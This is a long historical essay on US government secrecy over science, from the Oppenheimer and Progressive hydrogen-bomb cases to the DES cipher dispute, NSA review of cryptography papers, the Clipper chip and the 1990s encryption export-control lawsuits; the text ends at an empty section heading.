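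The most famous case was Oppenheimer's. The commission suspended his clearance in December 1953, and the following spring a three-member board heard charges about his past communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The board found him loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the commissioners upheld the result four to one. (The Energy Department vacated the decision in 2022.) A scientist could conclude that unwelcome advice could end a government career even for someone who kept secrets. Hundreds of people at Los Alamos signed a protest because they thought the commission had acted unfairly, yet the laboratory kept working and they kept its secrets. A simple version of the consent view doesn't easily explain this.

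Censorship was harshest over the hydrogen bomb. After Truman decided in 1950 to pursue it, officials ordered everyone in the nuclear programme not to discuss technical information about it. Wellerstein explains in *From classified to commonplace* that this distorted the public debate. People could still argue that the bomb was immoral or would provoke the Soviet Union. But the public didn't hear that American cities, many of them on the coasts, were more vulnerable to hydrogen bombs than Soviet cities, or that building the new bombs would slow production of atomic ones.

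Bethe's article for *Scientific American* opposed the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine destroyed the printed copies that March. The publisher, Gerard Piel, complained that the statements the commission wanted removed were already public, but he and Bethe complied. Scientists who obeyed the order kept telling audiences that secrecy prevented them from saying more. This helped create the myth that the hydrogen bomb had one great secret, although Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam didn't find a workable design until early 1951.

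### The Progressive case

For nearly three decades, hardly anyone publicly challenged the secrecy around how the hydrogen bomb worked. In 1976 Herbert York, a former head of Livermore, published a book that strongly criticized the secrecy around the decision to build the bomb, but he refused to reveal the central technical fact of its design. Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, read the book and decided to find out what that fact was. He thought secrecy made ordinary citizens leave nuclear weapons to the experts.

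Morland spent two years reading public sources, including encyclopedia articles, and talking to physicists and former laboratory staff. He worked out that radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate package of fusion fuel, and wrote this up for *The Progressive*. In March 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to block the article. The government suspected that Morland had received classified information, but argued that the article was Restricted Data even if he had used only public sources.

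Physicists disagreed about the case. Bethe, who had once been censored himself, gave a sworn statement supporting the government. Four physicists at Argonne opposed the censorship and complained to Senator John Glenn that the government's own court filings had revealed information. They took a risk because they worked at a government laboratory, although Argonne designed reactors, not bombs.

The government had failed to protect some of its own secrets, which didn't help its case. In May 1979 a researcher looking for material for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report on weapon design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Quist traces the mistake to the large declassification review of the 1970s. In one 33-day period at Los Alamos, about 25 people checked 388,092 documents, or roughly 470 per person per day. Congress's auditors later found that 6% of the documents reviewers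 declassified there in 1973 should have stayed classified.

The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a different account of the design. Morland then presented his discovery at a press conference, which bored the reporters. Many of his allies in the anti-nuclear movement thought the article rash. Wellerstein thinks it mainly showed that a lack of information had not been the obstacle, since building a hydrogen bomb also required atomic bombs and a large nuclear industry. Four other countries had tested hydrogen bombs before 1979, so classification had kept the secret from the American public much better than from foreign governments.

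### Agreement, dependence and sorting

Scientists probably agreed most strongly with secrecy about weapon design. Manley reported such agreement among reviewers in 1950, and York, long after leaving Livermore, withheld the central fact from a book that attacked secrecy. Even the college students who designed atomic bombs from public sources in the 1970s, to show how easy it was, agreed to censor themselves. York could still have gone to prison, and the students might have feared prosecution. But Wellerstein's simpler explanation is that people left the hydrogen bomb secret alone because no one wanted more hydrogen bombs in the world.

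Reactor specialists seem to have accepted secrecy more from resignation than agreement. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955, they presented work that had been secret only months before. New journals and professional societies soon followed, and Johnston describes a pent-up pressure for more freedom to publish. The specialists' warm welcome for the end of the old restrictions suggests that they had not thought them justified. The government had avoided a long fight over reactors by relaxing those restrictions. Scientists came to live with classification partly because it was increasingly limited to the area where most of them already supported it.

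Dependence and fear are harder to measure because their effects are mostly things that didn't happen. Wellerstein knows of no significant challenge to Restricted Data in the 1950s and 1960s, and thinks this was largely because few people dared. The clearance hearings of Vought and Oppenheimer make that plausible, but people who agreed with the rules would have kept just as quiet. FBI screening and scientists' self-selection probably account for much of the contentment Gusterson found at Livermore.

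Archives and interviews with current staff can't separate these causes very well. A better study would have asked the same physicists about secrecy before they joined a laboratory, several years later, and again after they left. If they already approved when they applied, sorting would be the best explanation. If their approval rose after they joined and fell once they had other jobs, dependence would be more likely. An even better comparison would be with applicants who were denied clearance for reasons unrelated to their own opinions, such as a relative's politics, because they would show what similar people thought of secrecy without having lived under it.

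Historians could still try a rougher test by checking whether laboratory scientists complained about secrecy more openly in 1963, when jobs were plentiful, than in 1971, when they were scarce. Even this test would be hard to interpret, because the Vietnam War was turning many Americans against government secrecy just as the jobs disappeared.

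## The Data Encryption Standard and the bargain over cryptography papers

Cryptography had no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. Presidential orders covered other classified information, but only what the government owned, produced or controlled, so a professor who invented a cipher without official help could normally publish it. This gap hardly mattered before the 1970s, because nearly all the Americans who knew the subject well worked for the NSA or its contractors. Landau writes in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that physicists lost their freedom from government control with Los Alamos, and biologists lost theirs in 1976, when the National Institutes of Health began to regulate genetic engineering experiments. Mathematicians kept their freedom until the NSA took an interest in their papers.

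### A public cipher with secret design reasons

In 1968 the National Bureau of Standards, the civilian agency now called NIST, began to study how to protect the data on government computers. It asked the NSA for advice and invited companies to submit ciphers in 1973 and again in 1974. The bureau chose a cipher from IBM, which had already sold a cash transaction system that used encryption. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, the bureau published the design in March 1975, received many comments and held two public workshops in 1976. The cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The government meant it for unclassified data, and banks used it for money transfers.

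DES encrypts 64 bits of data at a time with a 56-bit key. It splits the data into two halves and processes them in 16 rounds. In each round it expands one half from 32 bits to 48, combines it with 48 bits of the key, and feeds the result into eight substitution tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. It uses the resulting 32 bits to alter the other half, then swaps the halves.

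The cipher's security depends on the S-boxes. Diffie and Hellman, in *An Introduction to Cryptography*, explain that every other step is linear, so an attacker could write it as simple equations and solve them. If the S-boxes were linear too, someone with a single block of data in both original and encrypted form could calculate the key. The bureau had published the S-box tables, but IBM wouldn't fully explain why it had chosen those values.

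This became the main complaint at the second workshop, in September 1976, which 42 people from government, industry and universities attended. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) summarizes the arguments. Participants could see that the S-boxes weren't random. IBM's Walter Tuchman replied that the company had chosen them to make the cipher stronger, and had inadvertently used classified design principles. The NSA had asked IBM to keep those principles secret, along with the details of every attack IBM had tried on its own cipher. Tuchman could say only that 17 person-years of analysis had found no shortcut.

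John Scantlin's company, Lexar, was considering DES for transferring large sums of money. Scantlin said the company knew how the cipher worked but not why, and that the more they studied the S-boxes, the more they worried about a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that lets someone who knows about it read the messages. The workshop's chairman thought the idea foolish. Robert Morris of Bell Labs had no objection to deliberately chosen S-boxes, but the reluctance to discuss their design shocked him.

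Despite their distrust, most of these people accepted that IBM had designed the S-boxes to strengthen the cipher, and the consensus was that the government should adopt DES for the time being. Even Martin Hellman, the standard's best-known critic, agreed that it was probably the best available, though he wanted the classified material released.

### The arithmetic of a 56-bit key

Hellman and his student Whitfield Diffie also thought the key was too short. They published the full argument as *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (1977). A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 7.2 × 10^16. Diffie and Hellman proposed a machine with a million chips, each testing one key every microsecond, so that together they would test 10^12 keys a second:

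7.2 × 10^16 ÷ 10^12 = 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours

Diffie and Hellman estimated that the machine would cost $20 million, or about $11,000 a day if it lasted five years. On average it would find the right key halfway through the search, after ten hours, so each key would cost roughly $4,600. They rounded the full search up to a day and put the cost at $5,000 a key.

Each bit added to a key doubles the number of possible keys. The same machine would need about 213 days to try every 64-bit key, but less than five minutes to try every 48-bit key. Hellman saw no technical obstacle to a much longer key.

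Diffie and Hellman conceded that only a large intelligence agency could secretly build a $20 million machine at the time. But the cost of computing was falling tenfold every five years, so the machine would cost $200,000 within a decade. They also worried that the secret design might make the short key even easier to find. If someone found a weakness in the S-boxes that revealed ten bits of the key, the search would shrink by a factor of 1,024. The machine would then cost about $20,000, and finding each key would cost about $5.

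The government and IBM disputed the estimate. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) reports that the standards bureau said its existing computers would need 17,000 years. Specialized machines were the real issue, though, and opinions about those varied enormously:

| Who made the estimate | Cost of the machine | Time to try every key |
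| --- | --- | --- |
| Diffie and Hellman | $20 million | About a day |
| Most participants at the first 1976 workshop | $10–12 million | 6 months to 10 years |
| One scientist at that workshop | $72 million, by 1990 | Within a day |
| Walter Tuchman of IBM | About $200 million, not before 1981 | About a day |
| NSA | No figure | About 91 years |

Tuchman thought Diffie and Hellman's price was too low by a factor of ten, but if costs fell as fast as the two expected, five years of progress would make up the difference. The National Bureau of Standards' report on the first workshop gave some support to their optimism, with a forecast that the number of logic circuits on a chip would grow from about 3,000 in 1975 to about 250,000 in 1981.

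*NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography* (2022), a cr.yp.to blog post by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, a fierce critic of the NSA, provides a check on the estimates. Projected forward to 1997, Diffie and Hellman's figures imply a cost of about $1 a key and the NSA's imply about $30,000. A detailed design for a machine that year came to $13 a key, so Diffie and Hellman's estimate was too low by a factor of 13 and the NSA's was too high by a factor of more than 2,000. However, the agency had vouched for DES for only about ten years, and nobody publicly broke a DES message by trying keys until 1997.

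The NSA also handled the argument badly. In January 1976, two of its staff came to a small meeting in California and told Hellman that he was wrong about the key, but that he would gravely harm national security if he kept talking about it. In Corrigan-Gibbs's *Interview with Martin Hellman* (2014), Hellman recalls that this made no sense to him, and that he concluded they really meant he was right. They might also have meant that publicity would alert foreign governments to weaknesses in their own codes, which was one of the agency's real fears, but Hellman could not tell without an explanation. A member of a standards committee had already advised him that his problem was political and that he should go to the newspapers and Congress.

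Congress did look into it. In April 1978 the Senate committee's staff reported that the NSA had convinced IBM that a smaller key was sufficient and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. They also found that the overwhelming majority of scientists they consulted thought DES secure enough for at least five to ten years. This was the kind of outside check that might have restored trust, except that the full study was classified and the public got a four-page summary. (Declassified documents later showed that the NSA had wanted an even shorter key, and IBM's account showed that the secret design principles had strengthened the S-boxes.)

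### Meyer's letter and Stanford's legal advice

During this dispute, Joseph Meyer wrote his July 1977 letter to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). He accused its groups of "publishing and exporting" articles on encryption. He listed the issues that contained Hellman's papers, without naming Hellman, and suggested that the authors and the institute might have broken laws on arms trafficking, atomic secrets and classified information. An IEEE official circulated the letter to members without comment. After reporters at *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA, many people assumed that the agency had prompted the letter.

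The Senate committee cleared the agency over Meyer's letter and concluded that the government had not harassed scientists in the field. But it also found that the vague rules created uncertainty that was itself bad for creative scholarship. A researcher who can't tell whether a paper is legal may drop it even if no official objects.

Hellman wrote to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, for advice. In his memo, which Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes, Hellman granted that secret cryptography had been enormously useful to the Allies in the Second World War. But he argued that businesses now needed good encryption too, and that weak commercial encryption itself threatened national security. He based his argument on what the country needed rather than on a scientist's right to publish.

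Schwartz thought that neither the executive order on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act prohibited Hellman's papers. The remaining law was the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, which, read broadly, might treat a talk as an export of weapons. Hellman, as quoted in SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*, thought the penalty was something like five years in jail. Schwartz doubted that a prosecution under the act would survive a First Amendment challenge on free speech grounds. He gave his opinion three days before the October symposium. Hellman went ahead with the talk, and the government did nothing.

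### A secrecy order that didn't last

The NSA had stronger legal authority when an inventor applied for a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government could order an applicant to keep the invention secret, whoever had paid for the work. The government used this power to silence George Davida in April 1978. The similar order in Seattle covered an inexpensive voice scrambler that three engineers planned to sell.

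If Davida had simply published the design, the order could not have stopped him in time. The law therefore most heavily restricted inventors who told the government what they had made. Even so, publicity led the government to withdraw both orders by October 1978. The House Committee on Government Operations (1980) later examined patent secrecy, public cryptography and Restricted Data in a single report.

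### Inman's appeal and the fight over grants

Admiral Bobby Inman became director of the NSA on the day Meyer wrote his letter. Inman didn't understand why academics cared about encryption, since as far as he knew the only buyers outside government were drug dealers. He went to California to ask them. The researchers told him that businesses would soon need to protect their computers and that the government wouldn't do it for them.

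An internal panel gave Inman three choices: do nothing, seek a new law, or try voluntary cooperation. He sought a law first. Hellman warned him that a law would backfire even if the courts upheld it, because angry academics might obey a ban on papers but would give a hundred talks before submitting anything for publication. He said Inman needed researchers who wanted to help.

Inman also made an unusual public appeal for dialogue between the NSA and academics. A cryptography journal published his case as *The NSA Perspective on Telecommunications Protection in the Nongovernmental Sector* (1979). That year he warned of a "very real and critical danger" that unrestrained public discussion would damage the government's ability to intercept messages and protect its own. He also said the charge of tampering with DES was totally false, but this was unlikely to convince people who couldn't see the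 evidence.

Research grants gave the NSA another source of influence. According to Wallerstein, two of its representatives visited the National Science Foundation (NSF) in May 1977. The NSF agreed to send them cryptography proposals for review, but said it would not accept a recommendation against funding unless the NSA gave reasons. The NSA had already failed to stop the most important project, having approved a grant that Ron Rivest of MIT used to help develop RSA, a cipher in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a secret key can read it. According to an internal NSA history, the proposal was so general that the agency didn't spot the threat. After *Scientific American* described RSA in 1977, MIT received 7,000 requests for the technical report.

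In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF that publishing the results of research newly proposed by Rivest and his colleague Leonard Adleman could seriously harm national security. The NSA offered to discuss funding the work. Adleman protested, fearing that it would end up classified, and the dispute reached the front page of The New York Times. The NSF eventually funded Adleman, subject to the sixty-day review.

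MIT objected to the same condition in Rivest's grant. It said the clause was unnecessary because it already sent all its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. MIT was willing to show the NSA its papers but not to be required to wait for a ruling. The two sides agreed on different wording, and Rivest got the grant in September 1981.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

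In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with money from the NSF. Its nine members included university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by their professional societies.

The group first considered making authors submit every cryptography paper to the NSA. It rejected this partly because it couldn't judge how much secrecy the country needed. None of the members had sought a security clearance for the work, so they couldn't see the classified reasons for it. They also thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

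Under their proposal, which Denning (1981) published as *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group*, the NSA would consult the technical societies about which subjects to cover, then invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would return each manuscript promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, but even the committee's advice wouldn't be binding.

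Researchers therefore had a voice in the rules, an explanation and an appeal to people outside the agency, which is most of what Tyler's work suggests they would want. Davida, a member of the group, still refused to sign and argued in a minority report against any restraint. He didn't think anyone could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared, with more reason than most given his own secrecy order, that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

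Many other researchers cooperated. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, a substantial share for a field in which a few dozen researchers published fewer than 100 a year. If the scheme had been running for about eighteen months by then, it had covered at least 30% of the field's papers from that period.

That was still too few for the NSA, which worried about a single "blockbuster" paper so far ahead of existing knowledge that it could do serious damage. If authors sent the NSA 30% of papers for review and a blockbuster was as likely to be sent as any other, the agency would have a 70% chance of missing it. Even if the author sent it in, the journal would be reviewing it at the same time and might print it first. The physicists' scheme of 1940 had been tighter, because journal editors sent in doubtful papers themselves.

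The review lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" because the uses for cryptography grew so quickly. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law review article that called for legislation, judged the scheme a failure. In 1982 the NSA was dealing mostly with a small group of colleagues at universities, and it expected commercial interest to draw in many more people. Companies with products to sell had much less reason than academics to wait for the agency's opinion.

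### The Corson report and NSDD-189

In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, urged researchers in several other fields to accept some form of government review before publication, because the Soviet Union was acquiring so much American technology. A National Academies panel studied the problem that year, partly because of earlier conflicts between academics and the government over cryptography. Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, chaired it.

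The Corson report, formally *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), agreed that the Soviet Union was gaining militarily useful technology. But the panel, which had heard classified briefings, concluded that very little of it, compared with what came through spying and trade, came from universities or open scientific publication. It recommended leaving most university research free of controls and classifying the small part that needed secrecy.

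The panel allowed for a narrow grey area between the two. Limited controls could apply to government-funded research if the technology was developing fast, had a direct military use, would soon help the Soviet military, and wasn't available from a less careful country. The sponsoring agency would then have 60 days to ask for changes to a paper but could not veto it. RSA probably would not have met the last condition, because its description had already spread widely.

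Wallerstein's account of the cryptography dispute, an appendix to the report, gives reasons to doubt that the NSA's scheme would suit other fields. Cryptography had few researchers and few troublesome papers, and the NSA understood the subject as well as anyone. An official reviewing papers on materials or biology would rarely know the subject that well.

In September 1985 President Reagan made much of this policy official in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The government was to leave the products of such research unrestricted as far as possible, and to use classification if national security required control. Officials could no longer attach vague conditions to an unclassified project. But the directive exempted restrictions in existing statutes, so the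 export laws that Meyer had cited still applied, including to encryption software.

### Law, independence and distrust

The NSA's weak legal authority best explains why it had to bargain. The agency considered Diffie and Hellman's method of agreeing on a key classified but had no clear power to suppress it, and Congress wouldn't grant that power. But the patent cases suggest that a law might not have been enough. The government had the authority to silence Davida, but public protest forced it to back down within about two months.

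Cryptographers' independence weakened the other forms of pressure. Hellman had tenure and a university willing to defend him, and Adleman could turn to the NSF instead of the NSA. Inman got the Office of Naval Research, which also funded academic work, to promise to coordinate its grants with the NSA. Some influence may have gone unnoticed, since agencies often don't have to explain why they reject a proposal. Still, unlike a bomb designer, a cryptographer could keep working without any one sponsor.

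Distrust affected the outcome less than the dispute over DES suggests. It made researchers insist on a voluntary scheme, but it didn't stop MIT from sending its results to the NSA or other authors from submitting theirs. Hellman himself had once asked the agency which subjects to avoid. This favours the consent view, because a request with an explanation and an appeal got cooperation that Meyer's threats had not. But the scheme was a mild test of consent, since the NSA objected to only two of the first 46 papers. Most authors lost nothing by taking part, and someone with an important result could have chosen not to submit it.

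Hellman doubts any official could have persuaded him to hold back his work in the 1970s. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that his ego was too involved, and that he had exaggerated every argument on his side. He still thinks publication was right, because businesses needed encryption, whereas nobody outside government needs to know how to make a nuclear weapon. But he would consider it wrong simply to publish a fast way of factoring large numbers, which would break RSA and expose the data of everyone who relied on it.

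## Civil disobedience, courts and the end of most encryption export controls

The disputes of the 1970s were mostly about papers, but those of the 1990s were about programs, which anyone could copy and use without understanding the mathematics. No law stopped people from encrypting their messages within the United States, so the government relied on its power over exports. *Stopping Science* (Banisar, 1999) describes how the State Department treated encryption software as a munition, like machine guns or tanks. A department official told a court that armies had long used encryption to hide their communications, and that its spread would make it harder for the United States to read the messages of foreign governments, terrorists and drug smugglers.

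### What needed a licence

Under the rules in force from the end of 1996, a programmer needed a licence to send strong encryption software to any country except Canada. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described these rules in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). Showing the software to a foreigner inside the United States counted as an export, and so did posting it on a website that foreigners could reach, unless the programmer took steps to keep them out. Most software was exempt if it was already public, came from fundamental research or was available abroad, but encryption software was not.

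Officials judged each application by whether the export suited national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or pass the application to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant couldn't challenge the final decision in court.

Source code is a program as people write and read it, before a computer translates it into instructions it can run. Exporting source code on a floppy disk required a licence, but exporting the same text in print did not.

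A 1992 agreement between the NSA and RSA Data Security, a leading supplier of encryption software, sped up export approval for products with weak, 40-bit keys (Landau 2014, *Under the Radar*). A personal computer could try every 40-bit key in about a month, and the million-chip machine that Diffie and Hellman had proposed in 1977 would have needed about a second.

### The cypherpunks

In September 1992 a group of programmers and privacy campaigners in California held their first meeting. They called themselves cypherpunks, and their mailing list soon had several hundred subscribers, many of them students, programmers or libertarians.

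Eric Hughes, a founder of the cypherpunks, explained their aims in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* in March 1993. He defined privacy as the power to choose what to reveal about oneself. He valued free speech even more, so he didn't want laws to stop people from repeating what they knew about others. Instead, people would have to reveal less by using encryption and anonymous payments. He didn't expect governments or corporations to grant privacy out of kindness, because they gained from knowing about people.

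Hughes considered encryption a private act and deplored any regulation of it. "We don't much care if you don't approve of the software we write," he told the cypherpunks' critics. He said the cypherpunks would write encryption software themselves and give it away worldwide.

Another founder, the former Intel engineer Timothy May, wrote more about what technology would make possible than about rights. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, May (1992) predicted that untraceable communication would weaken governments' power to tax, regulate and keep secrets. He conceded that many official worries were valid, since criminals and foreigners would use the technology, people would trade national secrets, and there might even be markets for assassinations, but he thought none of this would stop the technology from spreading.

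A better explanation from the NSA would probably not have persuaded someone like May, who already accepted much of its argument about the dangers. Fairer procedures might not have helped either, because Hughes denied that governments had any right to make decisions about encryption. But the cypherpunks were only part of the opposition, and many companies and academics on the same side had much narrower complaints.

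### Breaking, exploiting and testing the law

In 1991, before the cypherpunks existed, the activist and programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary computer users encrypt their messages with the help of RSA. He was responding to a Senate bill that year that urged communications companies and equipment makers to ensure that the government could read their customers' messages when the law allowed. Someone with a copy of the program put it on the internet, where people worldwide could download it.

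Whoever uploaded Zimmermann's encryption program probably broke the export rules, at least as officials read them. A federal prosecutor in San Jose investigated Zimmermann for three years and questioned several internet activists. The prosecutor dropped the case without comment in January 1996, so no court decided whether Zimmermann was responsible for someone else's upload. Officials did find that another programmer, James Demberger, had violated the arms rules by posting an encryption program online.

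Exporting PGP as a book was a legal way around the export controls. MIT Press published the program's source code in 1995, in a typeface that computers could scan easily. Volunteers in Europe later scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program from them. The government had noticed the loophole, and in the 1996 rules it reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

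The British programmer Adam Back wrote RSA in a few lines of code, and people wore T-shirts printed with the code and a warning that the shirt was a munition. The shirts were something of a joke, and wearing one was probably legal because printed code was exempt, but they made the export rules look silly.

Others tested the law by applying for permission to export. In February 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer in San Diego, applied to export the textbook *Applied Cryptography*, and the State Department agreed. A month later he applied to export the book's source code on a disk, and the department refused because the code was easier to use in that form. Karn sued, and in March 1996 a judge dismissed the case as a political question for Congress and the president. An appeals court returned it to the lower court after the export rules changed.

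### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed strong encryption that the government could read. Its Clipper chip would encrypt phone calls with a secret cipher designed by the NSA. The cipher used an 80-bit key, which would take about 17 million times as long to find by trying every possibility as a 56-bit DES key. Each chip also had its own permanent key. Two government agencies would each hold half of that key, an arrangement known as key escrow, and investigators with a court order could obtain both halves and listen in.

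Clipper was voluntary, but the administration promised to relax export controls on products that used it. AT&T had planned to sell a phone scrambler based on DES but switched to Clipper after the Justice Department agreed to buy 9,000 of the new devices.

More than 300 companies, organizations and individuals sent NIST comments on the plan, and according to Banisar only two, both individuals, supported it. Nearly 50,000 people signed an electronic petition against it. In a Time/CNN poll of 1,000 people, 80% opposed it after pollsters described it. Even the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission objected. Many critics disliked the NSA's role and the secret cipher, and expected the government to make the system compulsory eventually. The White House adopted the standard anyway in February 1994.

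Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a way to defeat the escrow. Each conversation began with a block of data from which investigators could recover the conversation's key. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything unless a 16-bit checksum showed that the block was valid. But 16 bits allow only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could send random blocks to a chip until one passed. Users could then encrypt their conversations with the NSA's cipher and send the false block, which investigators could not use to recover the key.

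The search was inconveniently slow for most phone calls, and it didn't help an eavesdropper. But a criminal who prepared in advance could use Clipper's strong encryption while escaping the surveillance that was the government's whole reason for offering it.

Clipper phones had also sold poorly. The government bought more than half of them, and Landau reports that buyers other than the FBI bought fewer than 8,000, mostly in Venezuela and the Middle East.

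### *Bernstein v. United States*

The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein brought the most important lawsuit while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. He had noticed that the government controlled encryption software but not one-way hash functions, which turn a message into a short fingerprint from which nobody can recover the message. He wrote a program called Snuffle that turned a hash function into a cipher, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. The source code filled less than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything by itself.

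Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish his work. Officials told him he needed a licence for the program, for instructions in English and for an academic paper about the method. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department conceded that the paper was not subject to export controls.

Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. She then found the State Department's rules unconstitutional, and in 1997 she ruled that the Commerce Department rules that replaced them were unconstitutional too.

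In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government therefore could not require them to get a licence before publishing it when the licensing system had no clear criteria, firm deadlines or review by a judge. The majority stressed that the ruling was narrow and that much software expresses nothing. Its reasoning did not rule out a licensing system with short deadlines and quick access to a court.

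The dissenting judge replied that source code is mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, and that most people want to use it rather than discuss it. He was probably right about most people, since few can have downloaded PGP to read its code. But Bernstein was an exception, and cryptographers needed readers like him to find their mistakes.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* reports that the appeals court withdrew the opinion in September 1999 and agreed to have a larger panel of judges rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to Patel.

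Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a similar ruling that lasted. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech, though the judges added that national security could sometimes outweigh that protection. They returned the case to a lower court to consider the new rules. The lawsuits established that the First Amendment covers code, but they never produced a final judgment against the export controls.

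### The changes of 1996 and 2000

The first reform mostly changed which department was in charge. In December 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved authority over commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and imposed new national security and foreign policy controls on them. Encryption software was no longer legally a munition, but exporters still needed licences.

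The rules of January 2000 removed most of the burden:

| Activity | 1997 to 1999 | From January 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Printing source code in a book | No licence | No licence |
| Posting source code openly online | Licence | No licence, but notice to the government |
| Selling mass-market products abroad | Usually a licence | Allowed with any key length, after a review |
| Selling custom products to foreign companies | Usually a licence | Allowed after a review |
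| Selling custom products to foreign governments | Licence | Licence |
| Having a foreign employee work on encryption in the United States | Licence | No licence |

Some controls remained. USIA (2000), a US government news service, listed seven countries to which companies still couldn't sell encryption software: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. According to a complaint posted in 2002 on Politech, a technology policy mailing list, cryptographers still had to send software to the NSA before showing it to foreigners. If the source code wasn't public, they also had to wait for approval.

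Bernstein therefore kept suing. A Justice Department lawyer assured Patel that officials didn't want researchers at a conference to email them about every change to an algorithm. In 2003 she dismissed the case because Bernstein faced no concrete threat of enforcement. Bernstein promised in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003) to return to court if the government changed its mind.

### Why the government gave way

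Officials have explained little of this in their own words. Mike Jacobs, who had run the part of the NSA that protects communications, told Landau in an interview, "We owned the space; we don't own it anymore." He was talking about expertise in secure communications in general, and his side of the agency had less to lose from strong encryption than the side that intercepts messages.

Landau gives more specific reasons for the NSA's change of position. By the late 1990s Congress was considering several bills to free encryption exports, and the agency preferred regulations that the administration could shape. Stronger ciphers and fibre-optic cables were already making interception harder, so the NSA wanted money to break into computers and networks instead. Giving way on exports strengthened its case for that funding. Defence budgets had also fallen after the Cold War, and the armed forces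 needed commercial security products. The FBI remained unhappy with the change, which looks more like one agency reassessing its interests than a general conversion to the cypherpunks' views.

Industry probably had the most influence on the final terms. American companies complained that they were losing hundreds of millions of dollars in sales to foreign competitors. The new rules lifted controls on the mass-market products the companies most wanted to sell, but kept them on equipment for governments and communications networks, which mattered more to the NSA. The companies then ended their campaign, and Congress stopped trying to change the law.

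The companies' argument was convincing because encryption was also available from abroad. Some American firms had set up foreign subsidiaries to sell it. In 1997 the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse the key escrow that American officials wanted. In December 1998 the United States did persuade the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement, to restrict mass-market encryption stronger than 64 bits. But the agreement didn't cover downloads, which were the easiest way to spread encryption.

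The lawsuits best explain why the government freed source code from export controls. Most software companies sold finished programs and often kept their source code secret, so they needed that concession less than researchers did. Bernstein, Junger and Karn had all sued over source code. The government also changed the rules while awaiting a rehearing in a case where it had lost four decisions. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the change, since officials may have recognized that the code was already widely available.

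Civil disobedience had a less direct effect. PGP made strong encryption impossible to recall, and Banisar thinks the government's efforts to restrict encryption only encouraged people to develop more of it. But Microsoft and IBM still needed permission to put strong encryption in products they sold worldwide, even after others had uploaded it illegally.

Companies also had more reason than the cypherpunks to be careful. Vendors told the National Academies, for its 1996 study of cryptography, that they had good reason to avoid criticizing the export system in public because they were in effect at the mercy of the officials who ran it. Their complaint fits the power view, since companies needed those officials to approve their products and programmers who gave software away did not.

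### How much the controls slowed encryption

Banisar, a privacy lawyer who opposed the controls, thought the government had delayed widespread encryption for more than twenty years. Landau explains how export rules could affect Americans. Customers wanted encryption built into the systems they bought, but companies didn't want to sell a strong version in the United States and a weak one abroad, so they often left strong encryption out altogether.

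Twenty years is probably too high an estimate of the delay caused by the controls alone. Demand for encryption was limited until people began making payments over the internet in the mid-1990s. Many companies were also slow to adopt encryption after most of the controls ended. Google didn't encrypt Gmail by default until 2010, and Yahoo and Microsoft waited until leaked documents in 2013 revealed how much the NSA was intercepting. The controls more plausibly delayed the spread of encryption by several years, mainly in the 1990s, when companies had customers for strong encryption but couldn't easily export it.

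The export controls were still a partial success for the NSA. They couldn't keep strong encryption out of foreign hands once PGP was online, but they helped to keep it out of the products most people used. The companies that made those products needed export licences, so the controls had this effect without the consent of the programmers who opposed them.

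## Whether distrust of the NSA matched the facts

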